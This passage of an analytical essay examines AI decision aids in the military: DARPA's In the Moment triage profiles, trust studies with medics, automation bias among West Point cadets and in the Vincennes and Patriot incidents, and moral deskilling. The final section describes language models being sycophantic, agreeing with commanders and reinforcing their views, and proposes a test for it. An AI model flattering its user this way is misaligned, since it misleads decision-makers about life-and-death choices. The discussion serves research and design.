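| Wait until it drives off | 0.2 | Yes | 7.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | Yes | 0 |

The small bomb scores best under the weights, while the limit rules out both bombs and leaves waiting as the best option. With weights alone, a valuable enough target can justify any number of deaths. A limit stays fixed, which is reassuring when the pressure to strike is great, but it also forbids a strike with 1.01 expected deaths while allowing one with 0.99. Designers can combine the two by removing the options that exceed the limit and using the weights to rank the rest.

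Both methods require somebody to name a number, which many officers can't or won't do, but software could infer the number from their decisions. An officer who strikes when the break-even point is 6 and waits when it is 15 seems to have a V between those figures, and further cases would narrow the range. But the software would also learn whatever else swayed the officer. In the experiment on proportionality, an irrelevant number shifted the academics' answers, and a machine trained on those answers would have copied the error along with the values.

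### Choices with no right answer

DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced the In the Moment programme to study decisions on which experts disagree. Its manager, Matt Turek, said that the usual ways of evaluating AI don't work for such decisions because those methods require people to agree on the right answers first. The programme therefore studies whether people would let the machine decide. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as the willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm.

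This aim goes well beyond decision support. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes a description of In the Moment in which algorithms take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities". General Rainey wanted machines to take over other work so that people could judge, whereas this programme explores whether people would also hand over the judging if the machine judged as they do.

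The first phase dealt with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too little time or equipment decides whom to treat first. DARPA (2023) assigned Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax to build the algorithms, and CACI to run the evaluation.

### From a medic's choices to a profile

The teams describe a person by "decision-maker attributes", tendencies that lead equally competent people to choose differently. The main evaluation with military medics used four of these attributes.

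| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | How far the medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | How far the medic puts their own safety first when treating someone is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far the medic looks for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones |

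Other studies in the programme measured attributes such as willingness to take risks, attachment to protocol, and concern for survivors' quality of life.

To learn a medic's values, researchers present a story with "probes", questions that force a choice between two things the medic might care about. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe with two casualties and five possible courses of action. Medics who care most about the number of lives saved tend to treat the patient more likely to survive, while others tend to treat the one in greatest danger. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per scenario. They used far fewer, about 12 per attribute in one study and 6 in the next, and six answers give only a rough profile of a person's values. They then used statistics to smooth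 the answers into a curve.

The result also depends on how the researchers label the choices. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios. In one, six wounded people reach a field hospital staffed by an expert and an inexperienced soldier. The expert can share all six with the soldier, giving each patient a moderate chance, or concentrate on three and leave the others with a low chance. Hu and colleagues label concentrating on three as the risk-averse choice.

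Suppose the first plan gives each of six patients a moderate chance of survival (0.5), while the second gives three of them a high chance (0.9) and three a low one (0.1). If the patients' fates are independent, both plans save three people on average, but the number of survivors varies less under the second, with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1.2. The software is therefore right to label the second plan risk-averse if risk means variation in the number of survivors. But a medic who thinks risk aversion means leaving nobody with a very poor chance of survival would choose the first plan, and the software would record that medic as a risk-taker.

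### Steering the algorithm

Hu and colleagues steered language models by describing an attribute, such as fairness, in the instructions. To make the choice steadier, they asked the model five times with instructions to be highly fair and five times with instructions to be unfair. They scored each option by subtracting its "unfair" votes from its "fair" votes, so an option with four "fair" votes and one "unfair" vote scores 3.

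Without steering, the best model picked the option labelled high or low on an attribute about half the time. With steering and the voting method, it matched the requested label 83 per cent of the time for high settings and 86 per cent for low ones. These were small models from 2023, so newer ones may do better. The test's designers had labelled each option themselves and counted an answer as correct if it matched the requested label, so the test measured how well the model followed a stated value, not whether the value was a good one.

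Kitware later moved the final choice out of the language model. In the method of Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, the model only scores how strongly each option expresses each attribute, from 0 to 1. Ordinary arithmetic then selects the option closest to the person's profile:

distance = √ Σ (option's score − person's score)²

The sum runs over all the attributes, and the method chooses the option with the smallest distance. This design keeps values visible because the profile is a short list of numbers separate from the model, and a person can read or change it without retraining anything. But Adams and colleagues tested the method on chatbot answers to everyday moral questions and on ratings of writing, so their paper doesn't show how well it works for decisions about the wounded.

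### One ambulance and two medics

A case from Hu and colleagues' dataset illustrates the method. A medic in a rural town is loading an armed robber with a gunshot wound into an ambulance that holds one patient. The medic's partner then reports that a second person, the clerk the robber shot, is inside a shop and hurt just as badly.

Suppose the software scores two options on merit and on continuing care, the tendency to stay with a patient once treatment has begun. "Keep the robber" gets 1.0 for continuing care and 0.1 for merit, while "take the clerk" gets 0.1 and 0.9. These scores and the profiles below are invented.

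| Medic | Continuing care | Merit | Distance to "keep the robber" | Distance to "take the clerk" | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 1.06 | Keep the robber |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.22 | Take the clerk |
| Carla | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 | Take the clerk, barely |

Ana believes a medic shouldn't abandon or judge a patient, and Ben believes the victim has the stronger claim. The same software uses the same facts to give each of them the recommendation that matches their own choice, and neither learns anything about whether that choice is right.

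Carla holds both beliefs strongly, but in this case she must give one up. The software recommends the clerk by a margin of 0.01, far smaller than any plausible error in the scores. If the display shows only the recommendation, she may not realise that she faces a dilemma. It should show her that her stated values support both options, and leave the choice to her.

Matching a profile could also do harm because, unlike weighing outcomes, it can favor the option that does less good. Suppose a medic scores 0.6 on concern for saving the most lives. One plan saves five people and scores 1.0 on that attribute, while another saves three and scores 0.6. If the plans are otherwise equal, the distance rule picks the one that saves three, because its score matches the medic's. A rule that gave any positive weight to saving lives would pick the plan that saves five. Adams and colleagues allow for other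 ways to compare options with a profile, and designers should use one wherever more of an attribute is better.

### What the alignment score measures

The researchers also need a number for how closely a machine resembles a person. Cohn and colleagues treat each attribute as a spread of tendencies instead of a single value, since people don't choose the same way every time. They compare the two spreads with a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

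JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

P is the person's spread and Q is the machine's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one spread differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for spreads that do not overlap. Subtracting this result from 1 gives an alignment score.

Suppose a medic treats the patient more likely to survive in 80 per cent of cases. A machine that does so in 80 per cent of cases scores 1, one that does so in 50 per cent scores 0.93, and one that does so in only 20 per cent still scores 0.72. A machine with the opposite leaning can therefore get a score that sounds like fairly good agreement. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the medic and the machine will make the same choice in a given case, which is what matters to the casualty. If the medic and the first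 machine vary independently from case to case, they will agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

### Does alignment lead to trust?

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, presents the evaluation team's results. The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and reports results for 64 of them. It measured each participant's attributes, then showed them the decisions of an algorithm steered towards a profile like their own, one steered towards a very different profile, and an unsteered baseline. Participants rated how much they trusted each one.

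Trust rose modestly with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the algorithm matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Both results were statistically significant, so the link is probably real, but squaring the correlations suggests that alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

When participants had to delegate the decision to one of two algorithms, they chose the aligned one over the baseline 85 per cent of the time. In the team's model, each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75, which would raise an even chance to 73 per cent. This forced choice shows which algorithm medics preferred, but not whether they would delegate to either if they could keep the decision themselves.

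McVay and colleagues also found that the attribute scores predicted what people did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, such as the order in which they treated casualties, which supports the idea that probes capture something stable. CACI led the evaluation, but staff from Kitware and BBN co-wrote the presentation, so the evaluation isn't fully independent of the developers.

The developers' own studies had more mixed results. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. They then redesigned the scenarios, adding an injury score for each patient, and found a link for concern with the number of lives saved but only weak or inconsistent results for quality of life. When they recalculated the scores from the same study with a new method, they found a link for both. The new method may well be better, but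 they changed the measurement after a disappointing result, so they need new data to confirm the improvement.

Smith and colleagues, some of whom also work for Soar Technology, tested 263 civilians with no medical training. Participants who made the same choice as the algorithm had 1.87 times the odds of giving it a higher trust rating. Smith and colleagues also claim that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the algorithm, but they found no significant evidence of this in their own regression. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* goes further, saying that the first phase showed that AI "can be effectively aligned" and that this makes people more willing to delegate.

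In Cohn and colleagues' studies, participants weren't told whether a person or a machine had made the decisions. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a British government announcement from March 2026, describes a trial that used the same methods and revealed the AI only after the exercise. The announcement gives no results. Hiding the AI is sensible because it keeps participants' opinions about AI from affecting their ratings. But the studies therefore show how far people trust a decision-maker who thinks like them, and a medic who knows that the "lead medic" is software may be less willing to delegate.

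All these studies posed value questions and measured agreement, trust and preference. None measured whether more patients would live or whether the choices were fair.

### Cybersecurity and conflicting attributes

DARPA originally planned a second phase on triage after mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, that phase began in April 2025 and expanded to cybersecurity and to cases in which several attributes conflict. It also raised the target for how often people should prefer an aligned algorithm over a baseline from 60 to 85 per cent. McVay and colleagues' result matches the new target, but it comes from medics. Their presentation offers no evidence that the approach works in cyber defence, which it lists as possible future research.

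Defenders of a network have to balance confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the system running). Suppose an intruder enters the network that carries requests to evacuate the wounded. Shutting the network down protects the patients' records and the unit's position, but a helicopter may then arrive too late. Two competent defenders could agree on what the intruder can do and still disagree about whether to shut the network down. They also have to decide quickly, which is why developers are interested in software that could act alone.

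Kitware says it has added a prediction of how relevant each attribute is to the case. Such a prediction could serve as a weight in the distance formula. Suppose the software predicts that merit is half as relevant as continuing care in the ambulance case. Carla's distance to "keep the robber" then falls from 0.81 to 0.57 while her distance to "take the clerk" stays at 0.80, so the recommendation flips even though her profile hasn't changed. The software has made a value judgement by breaking the tie between her two convictions, which is easy to overlook when the number is called a relevance prediction.

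### When the stated values are wrong

People are likely to trust a machine that shares their values even if those values are bad. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that personalised systems could amplify individual biases. They give the example of a medic who cares strongly about quality of life, whose algorithm might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. The medic would probably rate that algorithm as highly trustworthy.

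Steering by some attributes can also conflict with the law. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a case in which an unsteered model treats a thief first because his injuries are worse. When steered towards merit, the model instead treats the person who tried to stop him, citing that person's "moral merit". A military medic who passed over a badly wounded prisoner for the same reason would break the convention. A prohibition could remove any option that puts a less urgent patient first and leave the profile to choose only between patients with equal needs. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that somebody has to decide which attributes people may steer a model by. Affiliation focus would be a good attribute to consider first.

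Commanders also differ in their values, so algorithms matched to each commander would preserve the kind of wide disagreement that officers showed in the proportionality experiment. A single official profile would treat people more equally, but many commanders might lose the extra trust they place in an algorithm that shares their own values. Cohn and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to rules of engagement. But deciding how many bystanders may die is different from deciding whom to save first, and no study described here has tested this extension.

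Shared values aren't enough to justify delegation. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a person should also consider how accurate the machine is and what actions are open to it. In a narrow task, an accurate machine with somewhat different priorities can be the better delegate. A medic who shares Ana's values but misreads a pulse could do more harm than one who shares Ben's and reads it correctly. Trusting a machine with whatever problem comes up would require almost perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its knowledge.

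Some cases involve facts that nobody foresaw. If the clerk turns out to be pregnant, or the robber is a 15-year-old whom a gang forced to take part, many people would want to reconsider, but a profile made up of continuing care and merit has no score for either fact. The language model might adjust one of the existing scores to reflect such a fact, but then Ana couldn't tell how much it had counted. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* records a similar worry about DARPA's triage work, that algorithms may respond badly to situations unlike those in their data. Software could at least compare each case with the probes behind the profile and flag any that resembles none of them. It would miss some unfamiliar cases, because a system that doesn't record what makes a situation unfamiliar may classify it as ordinary.

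### Judgement as a skill

A deeper objection applies even if the profile is good and fits the case. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires, can't be reduced to rules. People acquire it through experience, by making decisions, living with the results and noticing what they missed. On this view, officers form their values partly by making decisions, so an engineer can't copy those values down as a finished list. If a machine takes over the decisions, officers lose the practice that made their values worth copying.

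The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the resulting loss "moral deskilling". It could begin unnoticed, because the first commanders to use such a system would have made hard decisions for years, and their profiles might be excellent. Their successors would have approved the system's recommendations instead. After 20 years, the force might have nobody whose choices a machine should learn from, and nobody able to recognise that the old profiles no longer suited a new kind of war.

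This argument is a prediction, and the In the Moment studies were too short to test it. It also depends on officers getting much practice now. Many never face a decision about civilian lives outside an exercise, and those who do may learn the wrong lesson if nobody tells them whom the strike killed.

The best reply is that stated values can be inspected, debated and corrected. Lawyers, other officers and perhaps the public can review a written weight, whereas a commander's intuition is lost when the commander dies or is posted elsewhere. If Ben's profile shows that he puts victims far ahead of offenders, a colleague can ask him to defend that ranking before he has to choose between two wounded people. Stating their values can also give officers practice in judgement, especially when they discover that two values conflict, as Carla's do.

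People need more than a readable screen to question and correct the values in a machine. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) reports that Athena AI, an Australian decision aid, shows its users figures such as the probability of blast damage and the software's confidence. These figures help people check predictions, but they don't show who decided how much damage was acceptable. The survey in *Position* (2026), which asks people what kind of AI they would want for life-or-death decisions, also distinguishes between being able to read an AI's reasoning and being able to change it. An officer might see that the software gives a value the wrong weight, and argue against it, but still have to wait a year for the contractor to change it.

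Inspecting a profile also requires moral judgment, the skill that may be fading. Someone who has never had to choose between two patients can read "merit 0.8" without grasping what it would mean to leave one of them behind. Forces that state values in advance could therefore require officers to regularly decide cases unaided, and give their reasons, before they see what their profile recommends. The probes that In the Moment uses to measure medics would work for this. Where an officer's answer and the profile disagreed, the officer and a colleague could work out which to change.

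## Whether people still judge after the machine has advised

An officer who decides a case unaided and then sees a machine's recommendation can keep the first answer or change it. Psychologists study two mistakes people make at this point: automation bias, which is following the machine's advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting the advice when it is right. Officers trained only to avoid automation bias may ignore good warnings.

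The best military evidence comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets a task that civilians in nine countries had done in 2022. They compared the cadets with 702 of those civilians, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten more. After answering, most received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers said either that this adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still going on, and they chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants then saw their first answer again and could change it.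 The experiment therefore measured how people handle advice on a question of fact that requires no value judgment.

### Counting the mistakes

The main results cover the five easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
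| Followed wrong advice, adjusted rate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high because they cover only the trials with wrong advice, while the 516 and 1,592 trials also include those in which the AI was right. If half the advice was wrong, as expected from random assignment, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258 trials, or 7.8 per cent, and civilians in 143 of 796, or 18 per cent. The adjusted figures differ slightly because they come from a statistical model that allows for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The model covered only 870 trials, probably because some participants had skipped questions used in the model.

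The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret. Four of the nine versions of each trial included AI advice, so 236 cadets who each saw five easier pictures should have produced about 524 trials with advice. The actual count was 516, which suggests that Kahn and colleagues included every trial with advice, even when the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who chose the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected right advice.

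A rough correction for how often people were right before the advice makes a large difference. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, and civilians 52 per cent. If each group did as well on the easier pictures as in practice, cadets already had the right answer, and no reason to change it, in 199 of their 258 trials with right advice. In the other 59, they kept a wrong answer about 30 times, or half the time. Civilians would have kept a wrong answer in about 304 of 382 such trials, or 80 per cent. Wrong advice can mislead only someone who started with the right answer, and on the same assumption it misled cadets about 10 per cent of the time and civilians about 35 per cent.

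Practice had no time limit, so these are only estimates. But the published rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, because the cadets may have been better at both parts of the task.

### How far the result reaches

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. Their own model gives little support to the part about AI, because neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice after controlling for cadet status. West Point also selects its students, and those who volunteered may have taken an aircraft task more seriously than civilians filling in a survey. The surveys were also three years apart, and in that time chatbots became common and many people first saw an AI make a confident mistake.

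The cadets' opinions fit the idea that they were discerning. They were more excited about AI than the civilians and saw more benefits in it. Yet more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

A 22-year-old cadet answering a survey is still in a very different position from a major working in a headquarters. The experiment also gave participants no chance to make errors of omission, a common kind of over-trust in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert. For example, an analyst might never look for a launcher that the software dropped from its list.

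The AI was also wrong about half the time, so anyone who noticed its errors had good reason to doubt it. Fielded systems should be much more accurate, which could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more errors by over-trusting an aid that was always highly accurate than one whose accuracy varied, so cadets might do worse with a system that had been right 200 times in a row.

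Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. Reassuring results may not carry over either, since a cadet can check a wing tip against a guide in seconds but has no such guide for a whole course of action.

### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger study by two of the same researchers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured how often 9,000 adults changed their answers after advice from an AI. People with the least background in AI did so 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

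These rates combine changes for the better with changes for the worse, so the peak alone doesn't prove that anyone trusted the AI too much. More direct evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. About 50 per cent of the changes made by those with little background in AI were correct, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot.

The study suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more confident without making them better judges of a machine. But it compared different people at one point in time rather than following the same people through a course. It also had few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

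The West Point result gives a reason to expect military operators to differ from the public on this task. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no such reason, and so had argued that the public could stand in for operators. Studies of the public may therefore overstate how often trained people follow bad advice, at least when those people can check it.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system, which combines radar with computer tracking, had correct data on the airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the aircraft was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, but the crew misread the data and concluded that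 it was descending at the speed of a fighter. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people under extreme stress rejecting a correct output.

The computer also helped confuse them. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Aegis had matched the airliner to a track number from the frigate Sides and reassigned the airliner's earlier number, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When the Vincennes' captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, his staff answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. They could have made this mistake without distrusting the machine, simply by missing the change of number.

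Meanwhile, too much trust did harm on the Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner, but he didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture.

The decision to fire also depended on a value judgement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out that the aircraft had come to join the fight. A captain who will hold fire only on clear evidence that an aircraft is harmless sets a low decision threshold for firing, and so accepts more danger to the people on the aircraft to protect his crew. Correct readings might have saved the airliner, but Rogers would still have had to decide how much evidence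 to demand.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews made the opposite mistake and relied on wrong classifications. Two of the 11 Patriot launches brought down coalition aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz and Kahn count three deaths and describe a chain of failures in which the automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification went wrong and the units routinely defaulted to the automated settings.

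The Patriot crews could have intervened. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon, which makes the system, describes it as having automated operations with a human override. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that with an inadequately trained crew it becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

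An order to trust machines less might have saved the coalition aircraft in 2003, but it would not have saved Flight 655. Both crews needed to be able to tell when the system was right. That ability depends partly on the organisation, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET study that compares how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis. Services can use similar technology differently, and their choices about doctrine, training and certification can make over-trust routine. The study adds that efforts to prevent it can succeed, though accidents remain possible.

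### "Accept, accept, accept"

People can also come to over-trust a machine slowly, over hundreds of uneventful approvals. GZERO Media relays Katrina Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

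This is one report about one man, and it doesn't include how often the machine was right or who checked the targets afterwards. He may have been using his time sensibly if 99 in 100 suggestions were sound and his click only passed them to another analyst. But if nobody looked closely after him, he had stopped doing the final check on the targets.

The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) compares such approvals with an older medical case. A treatment machine kept halting with poorly explained error messages, and operators had to press P to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it during a real malfunction and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

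If a targeting system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an officer reviews 50 a day, the officer will see an error about once every 20 working days. After a month of finding no errors, even a conscientious officer will probably look less closely, however many minutes the schedule allows for each target.

Habitually accepting a machine's advice is worse for value choices than for questions of fact. An officer who accepts a correct identification without checking it still has a correct identification. But if an officer approves a strike without considering the people it would kill, nobody has made the value judgement that the approval is supposed to record, even if the officer would have reached the same decision after an hour's thought.

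The habit could also cause the moral deskilling that Vallor describes. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, share this worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They compare the temptation to accept a quick, technically sound answer to what Aristotle called weakness of will, but they also think it imprudent to ignore a tool that would improve decisions. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether using such a system changes people's judgement.

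### Advice when no answer is correct

The term "automation bias" assumes that there is a wrong answer, so it doesn't quite fit a choice where neither option is clearly wrong, such as whether to strike a launcher now or wait until it drives off. Two officers may follow the same recommendation, one because it matches their values and the other only because the machine made it.

The closest evidence on officers and values comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the next generals and admirals will come from among them. Each officer read descriptions of a new military AI in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's precision, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved.

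Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in a system the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with a system that caused at most two deaths. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that kept some human control. Officers also trusted a system less once it caused more than about 20 civilian deaths, however much it contributed to the mission.

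Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. By that definition, a system that reliably killed 1,000 civilians could receive the highest trust rating. The officers rated such systems lower, so their answers seem to combine a prediction about performance with a judgement about what is acceptable. One officer said they would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, a trade-off that officers rarely state.

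Senior officers in the survey thought about civilians when they assessed a machine, which is encouraging. But the survey gave them the number of deaths, put them under no time pressure from an enemy and asked only for an opinion, so it doesn't show whether they would reject a recommendation when tired or rushed, or notice deaths missing from the screen. The results are also weak evidence about advice on strategy, the survey's stated subject, because the scenario described a technology used on the battlefield.

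Researchers could adapt the aircraft experiment to value choices by randomizing who sees a recommendation. Suppose 100 officers study the launcher case and choose to wait. Half are then shown a recommendation to strike and told clearly that the software has no additional facts, while the other half get only time to reconsider. If 15 of the first 50 switch to striking and only 5 of the second 50 do, the recommendation changed about 10 officers' choices even though it contained no new information about the launcher.

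The researchers could also ask officers for V, the launcher's worth in civilian lives, before and after the machine's advice. An officer who keeps V at 5 but now strikes has acted against their own stated value, because striking makes sense only if V is above 9.3. If V has risen to 12, the advice has changed the value itself. In the proportionality experiment, an irrelevant number had no significant effect on officers, which gives some hope, but a recommendation from a system they use every day may be harder to ignore.

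### Remedies and their evidence

Every participant in both aircraft experiments **decided before seeing the machine's advice**, so the experiments can't show whether deciding first reduces over-trust. It may well have, because participants had committed to an answer and saw it again before their final choice. An operator who first sees an aircraft already labelled "enemy" has no earlier answer to defend, and might follow a wrong label more often than the cadets did. Maven's video feed shows the yellow box before the operator has made a judgement. A trial should compare both orders and count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, since they may also cling to a wrong first answer.

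Checking against independent sources has better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it. But the machine's explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

A second source helps only if it stays independent and reaches the person who decides. Carlson had a second reading on the Sides but kept it to himself because he thought the other ship's crew knew better. Software could ask each crew for its own reading before showing it anyone else's.

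Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was unfinished. The rates for the young civilians were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice without regard to the label, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. In a headquarters, the label would help only if the tests had matched the terrain, weather and enemy of the day.

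Neither aircraft experiment tested displaying how uncertain the machine was about a single case, such as "70 per cent likely to be enemy". Such a figure would show an officer that a particular piece of advice is weak, which a general test record can't do.

**Training with planted errors** would give officers practice at catching mistakes, which they rarely get when the machine is reliable. If instructors plant one error in every 50 recommendations during an exercise, an officer who reviews 50 a day meets one every day instead of one a month. Instructors can also measure how often officers catch errors, which they can't learn from approval rates. For example, an officer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors is catching 60 per cent of them.

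The evidence for this is indirect. Hawley's experience suggests that poor training was dangerous on the Patriot, and the cadets' results are consistent with good training helping, but neither comes from a test of planted errors. Training also can't make up for a confusing display. CSET found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

Some of the planted errors should concern values. Instructors could give officers a correct target and an accurate harm estimate, with a recommendation to accept a risk to civilians that the target plainly doesn't justify. An officer who checks only the facts would approve it. Errors should be planted only in exercises, because in a real operation an officer might approve a false target.

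Refusals of the machine's advice are easy to record, but a force could misuse the record by treating a high refusal rate as good in itself. An officer who often overrules an accurate machine can add more errors than they remove. A more useful record would include the officer's first answer, the machine's advice, the officer's final answer and what later turned out to be true. A force could then count how often officers accepted bad advice and how often they rejected good advice, as the West Point researchers tried to do. Later events can't show whether a value choice was correct, so for those choices officers would need to give brief reasons for refusals and for a random sample of approvals.

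### Language models that agree with their user

A language model can also weaken judgement by agreeing with whoever asks, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train such models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. According to GZERO Media, the US military knows about the problem but doesn't yet have sufficient fixes. GZERO Media doesn't report how often sycophancy affects military decisions.

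Suppose a commander who wants to strike the launcher asks a model whether three expected deaths are acceptable "given the threat to the town", and the answer is mostly about the rockets. Another commander, who would rather wait, asks whether three deaths could be acceptable "for a single launcher", and the answer is mostly about the families in the street. Both commanders become more confident in the view they started with, without having read an objection to it.

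An adviser's agreement is evidence that a judgement is right only if the adviser would have disagreed with a mistaken one. If an officer is right about a question of fact 80 per cent of the time, the odds that the officer is right are 4 to 1.

| Adviser | Agrees when the officer is right | Agrees when the officer is wrong | Chance the officer is right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 30% | 92% |
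| Agreeable | 95% | 90% | 81% |

Agreement from the independent adviser triples the odds that the officer is right. Agreement from the agreeable one raises them by less than 6%, so the officer has learned almost nothing but may feel just as reassured. Physical evidence, such as a crater or a survivor, may eventually expose an error of fact, but no sensor can show that a model was wrong to tell a commander that their values are sound.

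A commander's trust in a model is a poor guide to how reliable the model is. Medics in the In the Moment trials trusted an algorithm slightly more when its values matched theirs, so a model whose advice fits the commander's values may seem more reliable than one whose advice conflicts with them.

Before buying a model, a force can test it for sycophancy by submitting, say, 100 cases twice, with identical facts but with the user leaning towards a strike in one version and against it in the other. If the recommendation changes in 40 cases, the user's leaning determined the answer in those 40. Designers can then reduce the problem by giving the model the commander's stated priorities and limits, which it is supposed to apply, but not the option the commander already prefers.

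Instructing a model to argue against every plan is a limited solution because it will object to good plans too, which makes the fact that it objects as uninformative as constant agreement. The content of an objection may still help. If the model mentions a clinic at the end of the street or a promise that the force made to the residents, an officer can check the claim and then decide how much weight to give it.
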